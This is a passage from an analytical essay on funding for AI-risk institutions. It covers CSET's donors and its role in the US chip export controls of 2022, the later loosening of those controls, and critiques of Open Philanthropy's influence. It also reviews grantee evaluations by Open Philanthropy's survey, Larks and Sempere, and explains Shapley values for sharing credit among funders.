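That money was due to last through 2025, and CSET has had to find other donors. The Hewlett Foundation gave $2 million in 2019 for work on AI and cybersecurity, and another $3 million in 2022. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) does not list Open Philanthropy among its 2025 donors. The two largest that year, Craig Falls and Google's charitable arm, each gave at least $1 million.

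Open Philanthropy is the only donor that has given CSET more than $10 million in total, according to the centre's *Funding Policy*. The centre has also shrunk, from 63 full-time staff in 2023 to a team that its new head put at 50 in 2025.

Some newer donors have a commercial interest in what CSET studies. They include Apple, Google, the defence contractor Leidos and Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that the export controls cover. Nvidia gave under $15,000 in 2025, too little to matter much to either side. CSET requires its staff to disclose their interests and says that its agenda comes from policymakers' questions and its own researchers.

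Helen Toner, who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman while on OpenAI's board, replaced Murdick as interim director in September 2025. She was still interim in April 2026 but had the permanent title by August, according to CSET's *Helen Toner*. The centre's new advisory board includes Alan Estevez, who ran the part of the Commerce Department that issued the 2022 controls.

### From the reports to the rule

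Advanced chips depend on machines that very few companies can build. The most important are photolithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon, and the companies that sell them for advanced chips are Dutch and Japanese. CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* argued that joint controls by the United States, Japan and the Netherlands could keep China dependent on imported chips. It predicted that China would very likely fail to build a competitive photolithography industry within a decade.

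Saif Khan, a CSET researcher, turned this into a detailed plan in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021). The United States and its allies would first refuse to sell China the machines, materials and software it needed to make advanced chips. They would go on selling China finished chips for peaceful commercial use, but not to the military or to anyone using them for purposes such as surveillance or designing nuclear weapons. Because China could not make its own advanced chips, they could always threaten to stop selling.

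By 2021 CSET could list citations by the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the National Security Commission on AI. These citations show that officials read CSET's work, but not that they took its advice. The commission was also hardly independent of CSET, since Matheny was one of its members, but it did recommend export controls to Congress in 2021. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called CSET and the commission the two most influential institutions outside government on this question.

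Allen was speaking to reporters for The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). It is the best account of how the policy came about and draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. It reports that by 2021 Khan, Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra had gone from CSET into the administration, along with Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission. They worked at the National Security Council and the White House science office and began turning their ideas into a plan there. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect who brought the departments together. A former Commerce official recalled that the group took the existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go".

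This is the best-supported step in the argument, although many of the sources were anonymous. The evidence doesn't prove that the ideas started at CSET. According to the same account, the group was told to work on chipmaking equipment as early as the presidential transition, so Biden's team may have hired them because it already wanted such a policy.

The rule of 7 October 2022 resembles Khan's plan in some ways and departs from it in others.

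| Khan's advice, January 2021 | The rule of October 2022 |
|---|---|
| Refuse China the equipment for making advanced chips | Adopted |
| Act together with allies | The United States went first, and Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 |
| Keep selling chips for commercial use and refuse only dangerous users | Licences for advanced AI chips presumptively refused to every buyer in China |
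| Consider controls on chips made abroad with controlled equipment or software | Adopted, by claiming jurisdiction over foreign goods made with American technology |

The third row shows a large difference. Khan helped design the rule, so he may have changed his mind once in government, or his colleagues may have overruled him. CSET (2023) makes the fairly careful claim that its work informed thinking about chipmaking equipment "across multiple administrations". On the chips themselves, it says only that after the government acted, its researchers turned to related questions, such as Chinese access to chips through cloud computing.

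CSET also says it helped lay the groundwork for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidised American chip factories. That claim is weaker because a worldwide shortage had already made chip supply front-page news.

### The policy's other authors

The first Trump administration had done much of the work. In 2019 it restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei, with little success, because companies said that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 it used an obscure provision, the foreign direct product rule, to extend the restrictions to goods made anywhere with American technology. It also put China's leading chipmaker on a trade blacklist and pressed the Netherlands to hold back its most advanced machines. McGuire said these actions showed that the government had the legal tools it needed.

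Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, backed the plan inside the White House. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) named him as an architect of it. Biden approved the plan but asked for narrow controls. Estevez and Thea Kendler ran the export-control work at the Commerce Department, and Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, later led the effort to get allies to go along. China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 added urgency.

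With all these people involved, controls on chipmaking equipment would very likely have come without CSET. CSET more plausibly made a difference to the ban on AI chips. The ban took effect less than two months before ChatGPT came out, when few people outside the leading laboratories believed that AI would keep improving as companies used more computing power. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* credits the administration with "quite some foresight". Without people who had spent two years studying AI chips, the government might have waited until ChatGPT made the chips' importance obvious, giving Chinese companies perhaps another year to stock up on Nvidia's best products.

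Open Philanthropy deserves credit for only part of this. Matheny had already held a senior government post and Buchanan already taught at Georgetown, so both could have reached the White House by another route. Khan's supply chain research most clearly depended on the grant.

### What became of the controls

The government kept tightening the rules until January 2025. Trump then removed some of them and began to trade others away.

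| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | A ban on the A800 and H800, weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China, and new limits on Chinese companies' branches abroad |
| December 2024 | Limits on the fast memory that AI chips use, and on more foreign-made equipment, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands |
| January 2025 | The "AI diffusion rule", which would have restricted AI chip exports to all but 18 close allies |
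| May 2025 | Trump's Commerce Department withdraws the diffusion rule |
| August 2025 | The administration lifts its own recent ban on Nvidia's H20 chip in return for 15% of the sales |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell China the H200, a stronger relative of the H100 that the 2022 rule had blocked |

The count of 18 allies comes from ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025). ITIF is a Washington think tank that generally opposes broad export controls.

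In August 2025 Trump also suggested he might approve a version of Nvidia's next chip, the B300, with 30% to 50% of its performance removed. Even with half its performance removed, it would outperform the H100. Khan told The Wire China that selling unlimited numbers of such chips would be "tantamount to canceling" the policy. A company that needs the output of 1,000 full chips can buy 2,000 half-speed chips and pay more for electricity and wiring.

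The government also has fewer people to run the system. By September 2025 the Commerce bureau in charge had lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on export policy and licences, and the White House had closed the office where Chhabra's group had designed the controls. Some members of Congress, however, want to tighten the controls. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes several bills meant to close gaps in the rules, including the Remote Access Security Act and the Chip Security Act.

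### Do the controls reduce the risk from AI?

The safety case for the controls has two parts. First, a long lead gives a country time to be careful. If American companies are two years ahead, they can test a dangerous model for six months and still be well in front, which they can't do with a three-month lead. Second, advanced chips are physical goods from a handful of factories, so governments can count and withhold them, which is hard to do with ideas or software.

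There is good evidence that the controls held China back. FDD (2025), a think tank that favours a hard line on China, notes that they limit the chips for training large models and the fast links that connect thousands of them. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) finds that they gave the United States a commanding lead in some important respects, though it doubts the effect will last. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary estimated that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than its companies wanted.

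China's AI companies have still stayed competitive, as CSIS (2025) acknowledges. In the first year of the controls, Nvidia could sell them slightly weaker chips that were nearly as good for training. Its revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, even as China's share of its sales fell from 21% to 13%. Smugglers supplied some of the chips that Nvidia could not sell. The controls probably made Chinese AI more expensive and somewhat slower to develop, but they did not give the United States a lead of several years.

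Critics argue that even this advantage will be temporary because the controls push China to make its own chips. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) made this case after the H20 ban cost Nvidia $5.5 billion. The Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, a partisan newsletter article, reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Chhabra replies in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the first Trump administration had already prompted this push with its actions against Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. His reply is convincing about the intentions of China's government, which was subsidising chipmakers long before 2022, but less so about Chinese customers, who had little reason to buy Huawei's chips while they could get Nvidia's.

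Khan's original plan was better on this point. It would have kept Chinese companies buying American chips, so that Washington could always threaten to cut them off. Once Washington had stopped selling, it could only offer to resume. Trump has since offered to do so in exchange for money, and he negotiated over other export controls to secure rare earth minerals. Neither deal concerned AI safety. Khan's idea had also allowed for bargaining, since he had suggested offering to relax controls if China cut its chip subsidies.

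Cold War export controls are a discouraging precedent. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) concludes that lists of restricted technologies grow over time, that this growth weakens enforcement and encourages allies to defect, and that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. The American rules on chips also grew until Trump cut them back. Japan and the Netherlands went along reluctantly, and their controls stayed weaker than Washington wanted.

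The more troubling objection for a funder like Open Philanthropy is that the controls may have intensified the race. Three weeks before the rule came out, Sullivan said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as chips. That is very close to the attitude Open Philanthropy had hoped CSET would temper. China responded to the controls by limiting exports of critical minerals, and Trump's AI plan of July 2025 aimed at "global dominance".

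Defenders can reply that the two countries were competing before 2022 and that the controls did not end all cooperation. In November 2024, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But a lead in AI improves safety only if whoever holds it slows down when necessary, and American companies have used theirs mainly to build faster. Unless that changes, the controls will have done more for American power than for safety. They could still prove valuable if governments agree to limit AI, because an agreement would probably rely on tracking chips.

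### One donor's reach in Washington

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The article warned that this network was pushing officials to focus on an AI apocalypse, which could crowd out other concerns and benefit AI companies with ties to the funder, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story for Fortune, called Open Philanthropy's influence covert. A few days later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several new groups, most of them linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time available.

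Some of the movement's members thought the article insinuated more than it showed. *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* complained that it portrayed the funder as "extending shadowy tendrils" into government. A commenter there took part of the criticism seriously but had the opposite concern. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, had written that many of the movement's institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause because they feared losing influence. On this view, Open Philanthropy's network was too cautious about the companies to press for the strict rules that Politico's critics imagined it wanted.

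CSET complicates the accusation. Open Philanthropy published its grants to the centre, so the money was not secret, although an official reading a CSET briefing might not know who funded the centre. Much of CSET's work concerned jobs, disinformation and harms that AI already causes, so it hardly crowded those subjects out. Its best-known policy cost Nvidia billions of dollars, but may have helped OpenAI and Anthropic by hindering their Chinese rivals.

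The fairest version of the complaint is that influence was too concentrated. One donor gave more than $100 million to a single centre, and a handful of its alumni then shaped a major foreign policy decision within two years. They had to persuade Sullivan, Biden and several departments, and both parties in Congress welcomed the result. They also faced well-funded opponents in the three largest American makers of chip equipment, which hired a well-known lobbyist and kept much of their business in China. Still, few donors can put that much expertise behind one side of an issue before most people know the issue exists, and voters have no way to object if the donor is wrong.

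### Data, translations and people

Most of CSET's work has been unrelated to export controls. By the end of 2023 it had translated 510 foreign documents, mostly Chinese, and published 192 of them. CSET's *Who We Are* gives a total of nearly 60 data sets. Its free online tools include a map of scientific research and a guide to the chip supply chain. Translations and data are useful even to people who disagree with the centre's conclusions, and commercial publishers have little reason to give them away.

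In 2025 CSET's researchers reviewed nearly 3,000 Chinese defence contracts related to AI to find out which companies were supplying the army. Officials presumably found this useful, and the centre says that it informed congressional oversight of chip exports. A 2023 study identified more than 160 American investors in Chinese AI companies. CSET says that Biden's later order on such investment "reflected some of the same policies" that the study recommended. This similarity doesn't show that the study influenced the order, since many other people were recommending similar limits.

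Some of the research has held up poorly. In 2023 the centre still listed among its achievements an early finding that growth in the computing power behind AI was slowing, but companies have kept increasing it very quickly since then. The error is awkward for the centre because its greatest influence came from arguing that chips matter.

The people who have worked at CSET may be its most valuable product. More than 70 Georgetown students had worked as research assistants by 2021, and former staff had gone to the National Security Council, Congress and other parts of government. In 2023, CSET gave more than 300 briefings and testified eight times. Those numbers measure activity, but repeated invitations suggest that officials found its experts useful.

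### Security for whom?

Some of CSET's work fits the funder's original worry. It published a series of introductory papers on AI safety and a study of AI accidents, and it funded technical research on whether general-purpose systems behave as intended. In 2025 it held a workshop on AI systems that do AI research, a subject the centre thought policymakers were neglecting. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, Toner wrote in Fortune that the incident exposed a major blind spot in AI policy.

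Catastrophic risk has never been the centre's main subject. Of the four priorities Toner set for 2026, only one concerns the governance of the most advanced AI. The others are the American and Chinese technology industries, the use of AI in national security, and data about science. The title of the centre's first spring symposium, "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition", uses the language of superiority that Danzig had warned about. He is now one of the centre's smaller donors, so he presumably has no serious objection to its direction.

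CSET needed this emphasis partly to gain access to officials. Those responsible for defence and intelligence want to know about China, and they would have had less time for a think tank that talked mainly about human extinction. CSET gained access by answering their questions, and it can now use that access to raise other subjects. So far, though, nearly all of its documented influence is on the questions officials asked. Its researchers helped the United States compete with China, but no comparable decision about accidents or loss of control can yet be traced to them.

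## What surveys and outside evaluators found across the grantees

The best-known attempts to compare these recipients date from 2016 to 2022. Open Philanthropy surveyed people in the field about what had influenced them. A donor who writes as Larks read each year's research and compared it with its cost. Nuño Sempere, who studies how to quantify the value of charitable projects, evaluated whole organisations and then individual grants. All of them belonged to the same small community as the people they were judging.

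### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy sent a long questionnaire to 242 people and received 217 replies. It wanted to learn what had drawn promising people into work on long-term risks, including AI and engineered pandemics, so that it could fund more of those influences. Its staff and advisers chose people whose careers they expected to do an unusual amount of good, mainly those they had learned of since mid-2017. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, reports that 61% had studied at one of 15 leading universities and that 39% had a doctorate or were working toward one.

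Respondents first named, without prompting, the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do. Next they rated 34 organisations, bodies of writing and meeting places connected with effective altruism. "Slightly helped" earned 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10. Harmful influences lost points on the same scale. Respondents then chose the three that had helped most. A fourth measure counted how many people had mentioned each influence anywhere in their unprompted answers. Open Philanthropy saw no good way to choose among the four measures and recommended giving them about equal weight.

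It also weighted each person's answers in proportion to how much good a few advisers guessed that person's career would do. Most weights were below 100, but a few were much larger. If someone with a weight of 100 said that an institute had helped a lot, the institute received 1,000 points, about as many as it would get from 33 people with a weight of 10 who each said only that it had helped.

Rose listed seven influences that did well on several measures: FHI, Bostrom's writing, Yudkowsky's writing, Peter Singer's writing, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and local and university groups. OpenAI, LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality did well on some measures but much worse on others. MIRI was in neither group.

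Although they don't account for costs, these results fit the view that the early donations were good value. Bostrom and Yudkowsky did much of their best-known writing while James Martin and MIRI's private donors were supporting them, before Open Philanthropy funded their institutes. The results also suggest that MIRI's essays brought in more people than the mathematics that Open Philanthropy later funded, though MIRI got half the credit for the workshops it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality.

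FHI ranked high even though fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents named it among their top four influences. That was enough for fifth place on the unweighted version of that measure. OpenAI did well mainly because its own employees had high weights and tended to say that it had increased their impact. They answered shortly before Dario Amodei's group left the company.

Open Philanthropy had thought that a few influences might be more than 100 times as important as the rest. The best scored only about 40 times as many points as the worst, and none got more than 10% of the total. This counts a little against hits-based giving, at least as a way to recruit people, because it suggests that most of the impact came from many moderately useful influences.

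### What the survey could not pick up

The survey collected success stories and did not invite anyone whom MIRI's manner or FHI's reputation had driven away completely. Respondents still reported negative feelings and harmful effects more often for influences linked to LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality than for others. Responses would probably have been harsher if the sample had included the people who left.

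The funder also knew who had written each answer, and many respondents presumably hoped for its money. Some of the advisers who suggested names worked at organisations on the list. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when the questionnaire named it, but 13th or 15th when respondents had to name organisations unprompted. Rose advised readers to ignore its ranking, but the same politeness may have raised other organisations' rankings too.

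Respondents also had trouble remembering what had influenced them. In a sample of 50, about a fifth named one organisation or author as a top influence but later chose a different one over it when shown the list. Most of the influences respondents described dated from 2015 to 2018, so the survey provides little evidence about CSET, which opened in 2019, or the later classes of AI fellows.

Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scorers on each measure because it feared people would read too much into a low score. Donors therefore cannot use the survey to compare the Cambridge centres with Russell's centre at Berkeley.

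Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* was much larger and open to anyone in effective altruism. Its respondents most often cited personal contacts (38.7%), the 80,000 Hours website (37.1%) and GiveWell (32.1%) as positive influences, and no AI institute was among the top six. Most of them were less involved with AI than Open Philanthropy's respondents, so the two results are compatible, but FHI's influence was probably strongest among people already close to its subject.

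### Six years of reviews by Larks

From 2016 to 2021, Larks published a yearly review of AI safety research for donors. Larks had worked in institutional investment and treated the organisations rather like companies, using mostly public evidence to compare each one's papers with its budget and check how long its savings would last. Larks gave little credit for outreach, partly because it was hard to tell who was responsible for its results, and thought that campaigning to the general public about AI policy was probably harmful.

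In an early review, Larks called MIRI a long shot but "basically irreplaceable", because nobody else was taking the same approach. Larks also praised the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Seth Baum's small think tank, for producing so much on about a tenth of the budget. The last review, in December 2021, covered a much better-funded field.

| Organisation | Spending in 2021 | Savings and pledges, in years of spending | Larks's opinion |
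|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Very impressive research in the past, but finances impossible to check |
| GovAI | Not stated | 2 to 3 | Quite good work, likely to continue after leaving Oxford |
| CHAI | $1.25 million | 6.2 | Enormous output and good links with other academics, but not all of it on existential risk |
| MIRI | About $7.5 million | 5.2 | Some excellent theory, but most of the work secret |
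| CSER | $1.3 million | Not stated | An excellent paper on competition law, but many researchers not focused on the long term |

In the competition-law paper, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield argued that OpenAI might break European Union law against agreements between competitors if it kept its charter's promise to help a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI. The better-known praise for the charter did not address this risk.

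Larks concluded that much of the best research now happened inside companies, where a donation would make no difference, and that several of the nonprofits had plenty of money. Larks therefore gave that year's donation to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individual researchers, and wrote the choice in a simple letter code so that readers would make up their own minds first. The fund was also the clear favourite when Larks asked the organisations which other group they most wanted to see funded. Larks warned readers to assume a conflict of interest with every organisation in the review.

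Several of these judgments look good in 2026. Larks had refused to give MIRI much credit for research nobody could read, and so had little to revise when MIRI announced that the secret project had largely failed. The long shot itself has not succeeded. Larks also told donors that Oxford had banned FHI from fundraising, but repeated the expectation that the ban would end in the new year. FHI instead closed in April 2024.

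The review also reported that MIRI had about $30 million at the end of 2021, which Larks attributed to recent cryptocurrency donations. Open Philanthropy therefore deserves only part of the credit for the savings that later paid for MIRI's public campaign. According to the review, CHAI had about $11 million in cash and pledges and planned to spend $1.75 million in 2022. At that rate the money would have lasted until early 2028, so the centre may not have been short of funds when its grant was due to end in January 2026.

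Larks's method worked worst for government policy. Larks assumed that no useful AI policy would come before leading AI researchers agreed on it, but officials imposed the October 2022 chip controls without waiting for that agreement. Whether or not the controls were useful, a donor who counted only papers would have missed the biggest policy change connected with any of these grants.

### Sempere's evaluations

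*Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (Sempere 2021) mostly left out the groups that Larks covered. Sempere had hoped to produce numerical estimates like GiveWell's but ended up with lists of questions and tentative answers. He also addressed his own reliability, noting that an earlier set of evaluations had contained significant errors in at least three of ten cases.

He judged CSER most harshly. After skimming its researchers' past work, he counted about five who shared his priorities, four he was unsure of and 14 who were "unaligned or unproductive". Readers of a draft called this almost unfairly subjective. The last category also combines two complaints, since a good scholar of disaster law may be very productive without sharing his priorities. About five of 23 is close to the share of CSER's work that concerned AI, and CSER had never promised its donors a larger share.

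Yet Sempere was enthusiastic about the parliamentary group for future generations, which CSER's researchers had set up. The group spent only about $40,000 in 2020, and he said that if it wanted to hire someone good, the group would be at the top of his list. He saw its closeness to CSER as a drawback, but it would have been fairer to count the group as one of CSER's achievements, even though it had not yet changed any government policy.

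He got the facts wrong on FHI. In June 2021 he wrote that it had expanded a lot and seemed to be still expanding, although the faculty had stopped it from hiring the year before. He admitted that he was relying on FHI's status, which tends to lag behind performance. He was right, though, to ask whether its operations would become a serious bottleneck.

His questions about CSET have also held up well. He asked whether it would ease or worsen an arms race, and whether it had real influence in the new Biden administration. He read its researchers' testimony to Congress and thought it careful and clear, but noticed that in their work on chips they still assumed a race between the United States and China. In the end he relied on Open Philanthropy's continued funding of the centre, which is weak evidence because the same funder had made the original grant.

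He was less sure about FLI, which colleagues described to him as "a hat which sometimes people wear". He also passed on a warning from Baum that Russell's film *Slaughterbots* had been poorly received by important people in international security and had made it harder for its makers to reach them. The film's supporters counted its views, which would not show such a problem.

Sempere roughly estimated LessWrong's output by treating 100 votes on posts as equal to two weeks of a researcher's work. By that measure, the 40,000 votes cast in 2020 represented about 17 years of research, from a site with a staff of about six. The conversion rate is arbitrary, and he acknowledged that many of the posts might have appeared elsewhere anyway.

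### How often small bets succeed

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) comes closest to the study of success rates that Wildeford had proposed. Sempere looked up the outcomes of 23 small grants, worth a total of $803,650, at least two years after the fund made them. Six had gone better than expected, five about as well as expected, and six worse. He could not judge the other six, which had received 36% of the money, because he found too little information about them online.

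He put the success rate at 30% to 40%, which disappointed him at first, but he then decided it might mean that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. The rate is much higher than the 10% in Karnofsky's account of hits-based giving because it measures a kind of success that is easier to achieve. One success was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about alignment. His views per video grew from about 20,000 to 107,000, which is a good result for the price, but nobody knows whether the viewers became researchers or did anything else about AI.

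### Nine grants from 2018

A year later, Sempere (2022) tried comparing Open Philanthropy's grants directly in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. He asked six researchers to judge how much difference each of nine grants had made. They compared pairs of grants, estimated the same values again by sorting the grants into groups, discussed their disagreements for an hour, and then divided about 100 points among the nine.

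Many participants attributed most of the value to a single grant and thought several others were nearly worthless. One attributed 71% of the value to the $429,770 grant for Allan Dafoe's group at Oxford, which later became GovAI. Participants also disagreed about whether some grants had done harm. These uneven estimates are much closer to what hits-based giving predicts than the flat results of the 2020 survey, perhaps because participants were judging the work itself and not only who had been drawn into the field.

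The numbers behind it were often inconsistent. Sempere checked whether the ranges from the first two methods overlapped for each participant and grant, and in 19 of 45 cases they did not. The initial comparisons by one participant, Jaime Sevilla, show how this happens. He thought the Oxford grant was worth about 33 times as much as the first class of AI fellows, and the fellows about 250 times as much as the grant to Abbeel and Tamar at Berkeley, which would make the Oxford grant about 8,000 times as valuable as the Berkeley one. But his comparisons of both grants with one to Ought, a small research nonprofit, imply a ratio of about 1,600.

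After the discussion, the participants mostly agreed. They may have learned from each other or followed whoever sounded most confident. Sempere had also given them a briefing that included some of his own opinions, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they were right.

He then tried to estimate GovAI's value directly. He assumed a 12% chance that someone would build AGI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then happen in Britain and a 90% chance that DeepMind would be the builder. If all that happened, he guessed, GovAI's work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%, largely because Dafoe had moved to DeepMind. Sempere calculated a 0.081% reduction in existential risk, but his figures multiply to 0.162%. When he replaced the figures with ranges, the answer rose to 0.52%. One reader objected that the model was too optimistic and left out GovAI's main benefit, training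 people for the field.

### Agreement among people who know each other

The sources agree most clearly that FHI and its governance team did valuable work, and Larks and Sempere agree that too little of CSER's work served their own priorities. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Larks cited Sempere's opinion of CSER, and Sempere pointed readers to Larks's favourable reviews of FHI and GovAI. Open Philanthropy's advisers chose the people who ranked FHI so highly and decided how much weight to give each of them. An evaluator who cared more about nuclear war or climate change might well have ranked CSER first.

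Larks and the survey differ more on MIRI. Larks valued it as a bet nobody else would make, whereas the survey ranked its founder's essays highly but did not rank MIRI itself. Both can be right, because a rare line of research may deserve support even if it attracts few people. A donor would still have had to choose between funding rare research and funding work that attracts people.

Regular comparisons of this kind then became rarer. *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (Eevee, 2023) drew a reply from Larks, who had stopped doing the reviews because they were "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and it was unclear how many people they helped. There is little incentive to produce such reviews, since a few large funders supply most of the money and can do their own research. Gavin's later overview, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, sorts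 the research by approach and gives rough figures for money and staff, but it is not mainly meant to advise donors.

### What nobody measured

None of these evaluations followed people after they joined the field. If someone began working on AI because of *Superintelligence* and later helped a company build more powerful systems, the book still received points, and it received more if Open Philanthropy's advisers had guessed the person's career would be especially valuable. Checking what the 217 respondents were doing in 2026 would show how accurate those guesses were.

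The published scores also leave out what would have happened otherwise. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that helps university research groups with hiring and purchases, asked about this in January 2022. Its 28 respondents said that 35% of the projects it had helped would not have happened without it, and that 54% would have happened more slowly or taken more of their time. Respondents may overstate the value of a charity that helps them, and 30 of the 58 people BERI asked did not reply. But the question is easy to ask, and FHI's scholars and CHAI's interns could have answered it too.

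Influence on government is harder to measure. Sempere suggested starting with CSET's list of AI recommendations for the incoming Biden administration and checking, after Biden's term, how many the government had adopted. The term ended in January 2025, so an evaluator could now do this. They would also need to find out which recommendations officials had already planned to adopt, and whether those that became policy made a catastrophe less likely.

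## Dividing the credit among funders

Most institutions in this history had several funders. FHI's later work, for example, may have needed both James Martin's early money and Open Philanthropy's. An evaluator who estimates each funder's counterfactual impact separately and adds up the results will usually get a total that is too large or too small.

### Why separate claims don't add up

Suppose a project needs two funders and achieves something worth 10. If either had declined, it would have achieved nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of 10 and their claims total 20. If instead each would have paid for the whole project had the other declined, each has a counterfactual impact of 0, although the project still achieved 10. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, compares this to Newton and Leibniz inventing calculus at about the same time. Either man alone would have given the world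 calculus, but it would be absurd to give neither of them any credit.

The Shapley value gives each funder 5 in both cases. It is the average amount by which the result grows when that funder joins, taken over every order in which the funders could join one at a time. Whoever joins second gets 10 if the project needs both funders, and whoever joins first gets 10 if one is enough. Each funder is first in one of the two orders and second in the other, so each averages 5.

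No other rule meets all of these conditions:

- The credits add up to the total.
- Funders who would add the same amount to any group get equal credit.
- A funder who never adds anything gets nothing.
- A funder's credit for two separate projects is the sum of the credits for each.

### A founder and two later donors

The rule is more informative with three funders. Suppose a project worth 10 needs its founding donor to start and then needs one of two later donors, B or C. There are six possible orders of the three donors.

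| Order of joining | Founder adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder, B, C | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Founder, C, B | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B, founder, C | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, founder | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C, founder, B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, founder | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The counterfactual claims are 10 for A and 0 each for B and C. They happen to add up to the right total, but they give B and C no credit, even though the project would have failed if neither had funded it.

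The founder's share grows with the number of possible later donors, because each donor becomes easier to replace. It is 7.5 with three donors and 8.75 with seven. Sempere applies the same reasoning to an organisation that has one job and seven qualified applicants. He gives the organisation about 86% of the credit, but that is the figure for six applicants, and the figure for seven is 87.5%.

### Trying the model on Oxford

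According to Sandberg, between 2005 and 2016 FHI got 60% of its money from the Martin School, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. If the Martin School was the indispensable founder and either of the others would have been enough to keep FHI going, the Shapley shares are 67%, 17% and 17%. These are close to the shares of the money only by coincidence, because they don't depend on how much anyone paid. Martin would get 67% even if he had supplied only a twentieth of the budget. This makes some sense, since Sandberg says Martin also argued for the institute in person when he visited Oxford.

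The model fits Amlin and the private donors less well. Amlin paid for research on insurance, which Sandberg calls useful but not a natural fit, while the private donors' money was probably easier to spend on FHI's own questions. FHI might have survived on Martin's money alone, in which case Amlin and the private donors deserve credit only for what they added.

Open Philanthropy is even harder to include. It cannot share the credit for *Superintelligence*, which came out three years before its first grant to FHI, so the early and late work need separate calculations. The late work doesn't fit the model, which assumes a second replaceable donor, because nobody else is known to have offered anything close to £13.3 million.

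Neither main funder was completely indispensable to the late work, either. Suppose that work was worth 10. Without Open Philanthropy, a small institute might have produced work worth 2. Without Martin, Open Philanthropy might have supported similar people elsewhere and got work worth 3. Martin adds 2 if he joins first and 7 if he joins second, so his credit is the average, 4.5. Open Philanthropy adds 3 or 8, so its credit is 5.5. If each were instead credited with the value that would have been lost without them, Martin would get 7 and Open Philanthropy 8, a total of 15 for work worth 10.

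These figures are invented, but they show how an early donor can get nearly half the credit for work funded mostly by someone else. Martin's school gave £2.5 million and Open Philanthropy gave £14.9 million, so under the invented figures Martin would get about five times as much credit per pound. The gap would be smaller if Open Philanthropy got back the money that Oxford never spent.

### Looking back and choosing what to do next

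Sempere wants donors to use Shapley values to decide what to fund, as well as to assign credit for past work. In one of his examples, two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units of value, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. A donor who wants to maximize counterfactual impact will prefer the joint project, because each donor can claim all 15 units. If both reason this way, they produce 15 units in total instead of 20. Under Shapley values, each would get credit for only 7.5 units from the joint project, so both would choose the separate ones.

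Shapley values can also mislead donors. Suppose two donors have $1 million each. One project needs exactly $1 million and does 3 units of good, and another does 1 unit for the same price. If both donors give to the better project, the second million adds nothing, but each donor is still credited with 1.5 units. Either would be credited with only 1 unit for switching to the other project, so both stay, and the total is 3 units instead of the possible 4. This is a counterexample to Sempere's claim that donors who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will together do the most good. A donor who asked what another gift would change would avoid this mistake.

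One solution is to treat decisions already made as fixed and divide credit only among people who are still deciding. A donor who knows that the better project already has its money then gets no credit for giving it more. But large funders deal with each other every year, and few of their decisions are really fixed. A funder that always takes others' plans as given encourages them to commit early to their favourite projects and leave it to pay for the rest.

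Donors should probably use counterfactual estimates to choose grants and Shapley values to report what they achieved together. EA Forum's *Shapley values* suggests a similar approach, using the values as adjustment factors so that funders do not count the same result twice. The more obvious remedy is for funders to talk to each other, which is practical because the field has so few of them.

### Who belongs on the list

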